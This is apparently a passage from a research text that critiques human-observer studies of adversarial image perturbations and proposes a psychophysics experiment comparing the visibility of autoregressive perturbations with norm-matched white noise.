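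All 28 observers in the IAP study had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. They are a good model of the engineers who scrape pictures, but less so of ordinary visitors, who may not know what to look for. SCOOTER's participants came from the general public, but the instructions taught them about strong noise, odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges.

In all these studies, people knew that some pictures were altered. Visitors to a website aren't told this and will probably suspect fewer pictures. A low suspicion rate among warned observers can therefore reassure a site's owner, but a high rate doesn't show that visitors would notice anything.

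Vision laboratories often test a handful of observers for hundreds of trials each, because this separates a person's sensitivity from their habits. The duck-and-rabbit study took this approach, with 20 people per condition and 300 trials each. Its results are precise for those people but are weaker evidence about everyone else. An online study with 50 people and 100 ratings each covers more of the population but measures each person less well. A researcher needs many observers to claim that a perturbation is invisible to the public, because the sharpest-eyed viewers matter most.

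An average over pictures can hide differences between them. A hit rate of 42% could mean that 42% of people noticed each picture, or that everyone noticed the same 42% of pictures. In a forced choice, 55% correct could come from a faint cue in every picture, or from one obvious picture in ten and guesses on the rest, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The difference matters to an owner, who could solve the second problem by replacing or skipping the obvious picture. A published table of results for each picture would distinguish these cases.

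### A test for autoregressive perturbations

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues wrote that cropping makes AR perturbations less perceptible. A single experiment could test this claim and compare the visibility of AR perturbations with that of noise of equal norm.

Borji describes a matched Gaussian control that serves as a suitable baseline. For each picture, the researcher draws white noise, rescales it to the same l2 norm as the structured perturbation, adds it to the clean picture and clips values outside the permitted range. The two perturbations then differ in structure but have the same norm, apart from the effect of clipping.

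Borji's data illustrate why the tests need human observers. At a norm of 5, a second neural network recognised 80% of pictures with the structured perturbation but only 20% of those with matched white noise. His five participants recognised 63% and 50%, a difference too small to be reliable with so few answers.

Clipping and rounding to whole brightness steps change the norm slightly, so the researcher should match the norms of the AR perturbation and the white-noise control in the finished files. The AR method can also give one colour channel more energy than the others. The white noise should therefore match the AR perturbation's RMS size in each channel, or the test would not separate the effect of colour from that of texture.

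The experiment could use photographs of 96 × 96 pixels and five patterns:

| Pattern | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| AR, cropped | The published method |
| AR, not cropped | Tests the remark about cropping |
| White noise | Baseline |
| Gaussian noise with the AR pattern's power spectrum | Shows whether the spectrum alone explains visibility |
| Gaussian noise with cycles of three to six pixels | Should be easier to see than white noise at 30 pixels per degree |

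The last pattern is a check on the set-up, because a test that can't reproduce Winkler and Süsstrunk's result for this kind of noise is probably not sensitive enough to compare the other patterns. The AR patterns should come from all ten classes of weights, because the classes differ so much in fine and coarse detail.

On each trial, the observer would see the original with two copies below it, one of them perturbed, and have to pick the perturbed copy, with no "same" option. The perturbation's norm would range from a quarter of the usual budget to twice the budget. For this picture size, that means ε from 0.75 to 6, or 1.2 to 9.2 steps RMS.

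The researcher would then estimate each threshold, the strength at which observers are right 75% of the time, and divide the AR threshold by the white-noise threshold. A ratio of 1.25 would mean that an AR perturbation must be 25% stronger than white noise for people to detect it equally often, while a ratio of 0.8 would mean that it can be 20% weaker.

The photographs should include skies, faces, foliage and strong outlines, with separate results for each kind. No participant should see the same photograph twice, because people learn a background and then find noise on it more easily, according to Watson and colleagues' work on entropy masking. Borji's protocol has a similar rule. The statistical model should allow for differences between people and between pictures, as SCOOTER's does.

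To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 70% and 80% correct at a single strength, an experiment needs about 290 independent answers per pattern. If each person gives 20 answers, and those answers are correlated as assumed earlier, it needs nearly 570. Testing five patterns would then take about 2,800 answers, or 140 people, for each strength and kind of photograph. Spreading the trials over several strengths and fitting one curve to them all would use the answers more efficiently.

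A different group should judge single pictures, half of them clean, so that the researcher can calculate d′, which here measures how well people distinguish altered pictures from clean ones. The perturbations could rank differently in this test, because people may accept white noise as camera grain when they can't see the original.

Both groups should see some pictures at their original size and others enlarged four times, always by the same method. At 30 pixels per degree, this enlargement brings the finest detail close to the peak of the eye's sensitivity. If it changes how the patterns rank in visibility, then whether AR noise is harder to see than white noise depends on the size of the picture.
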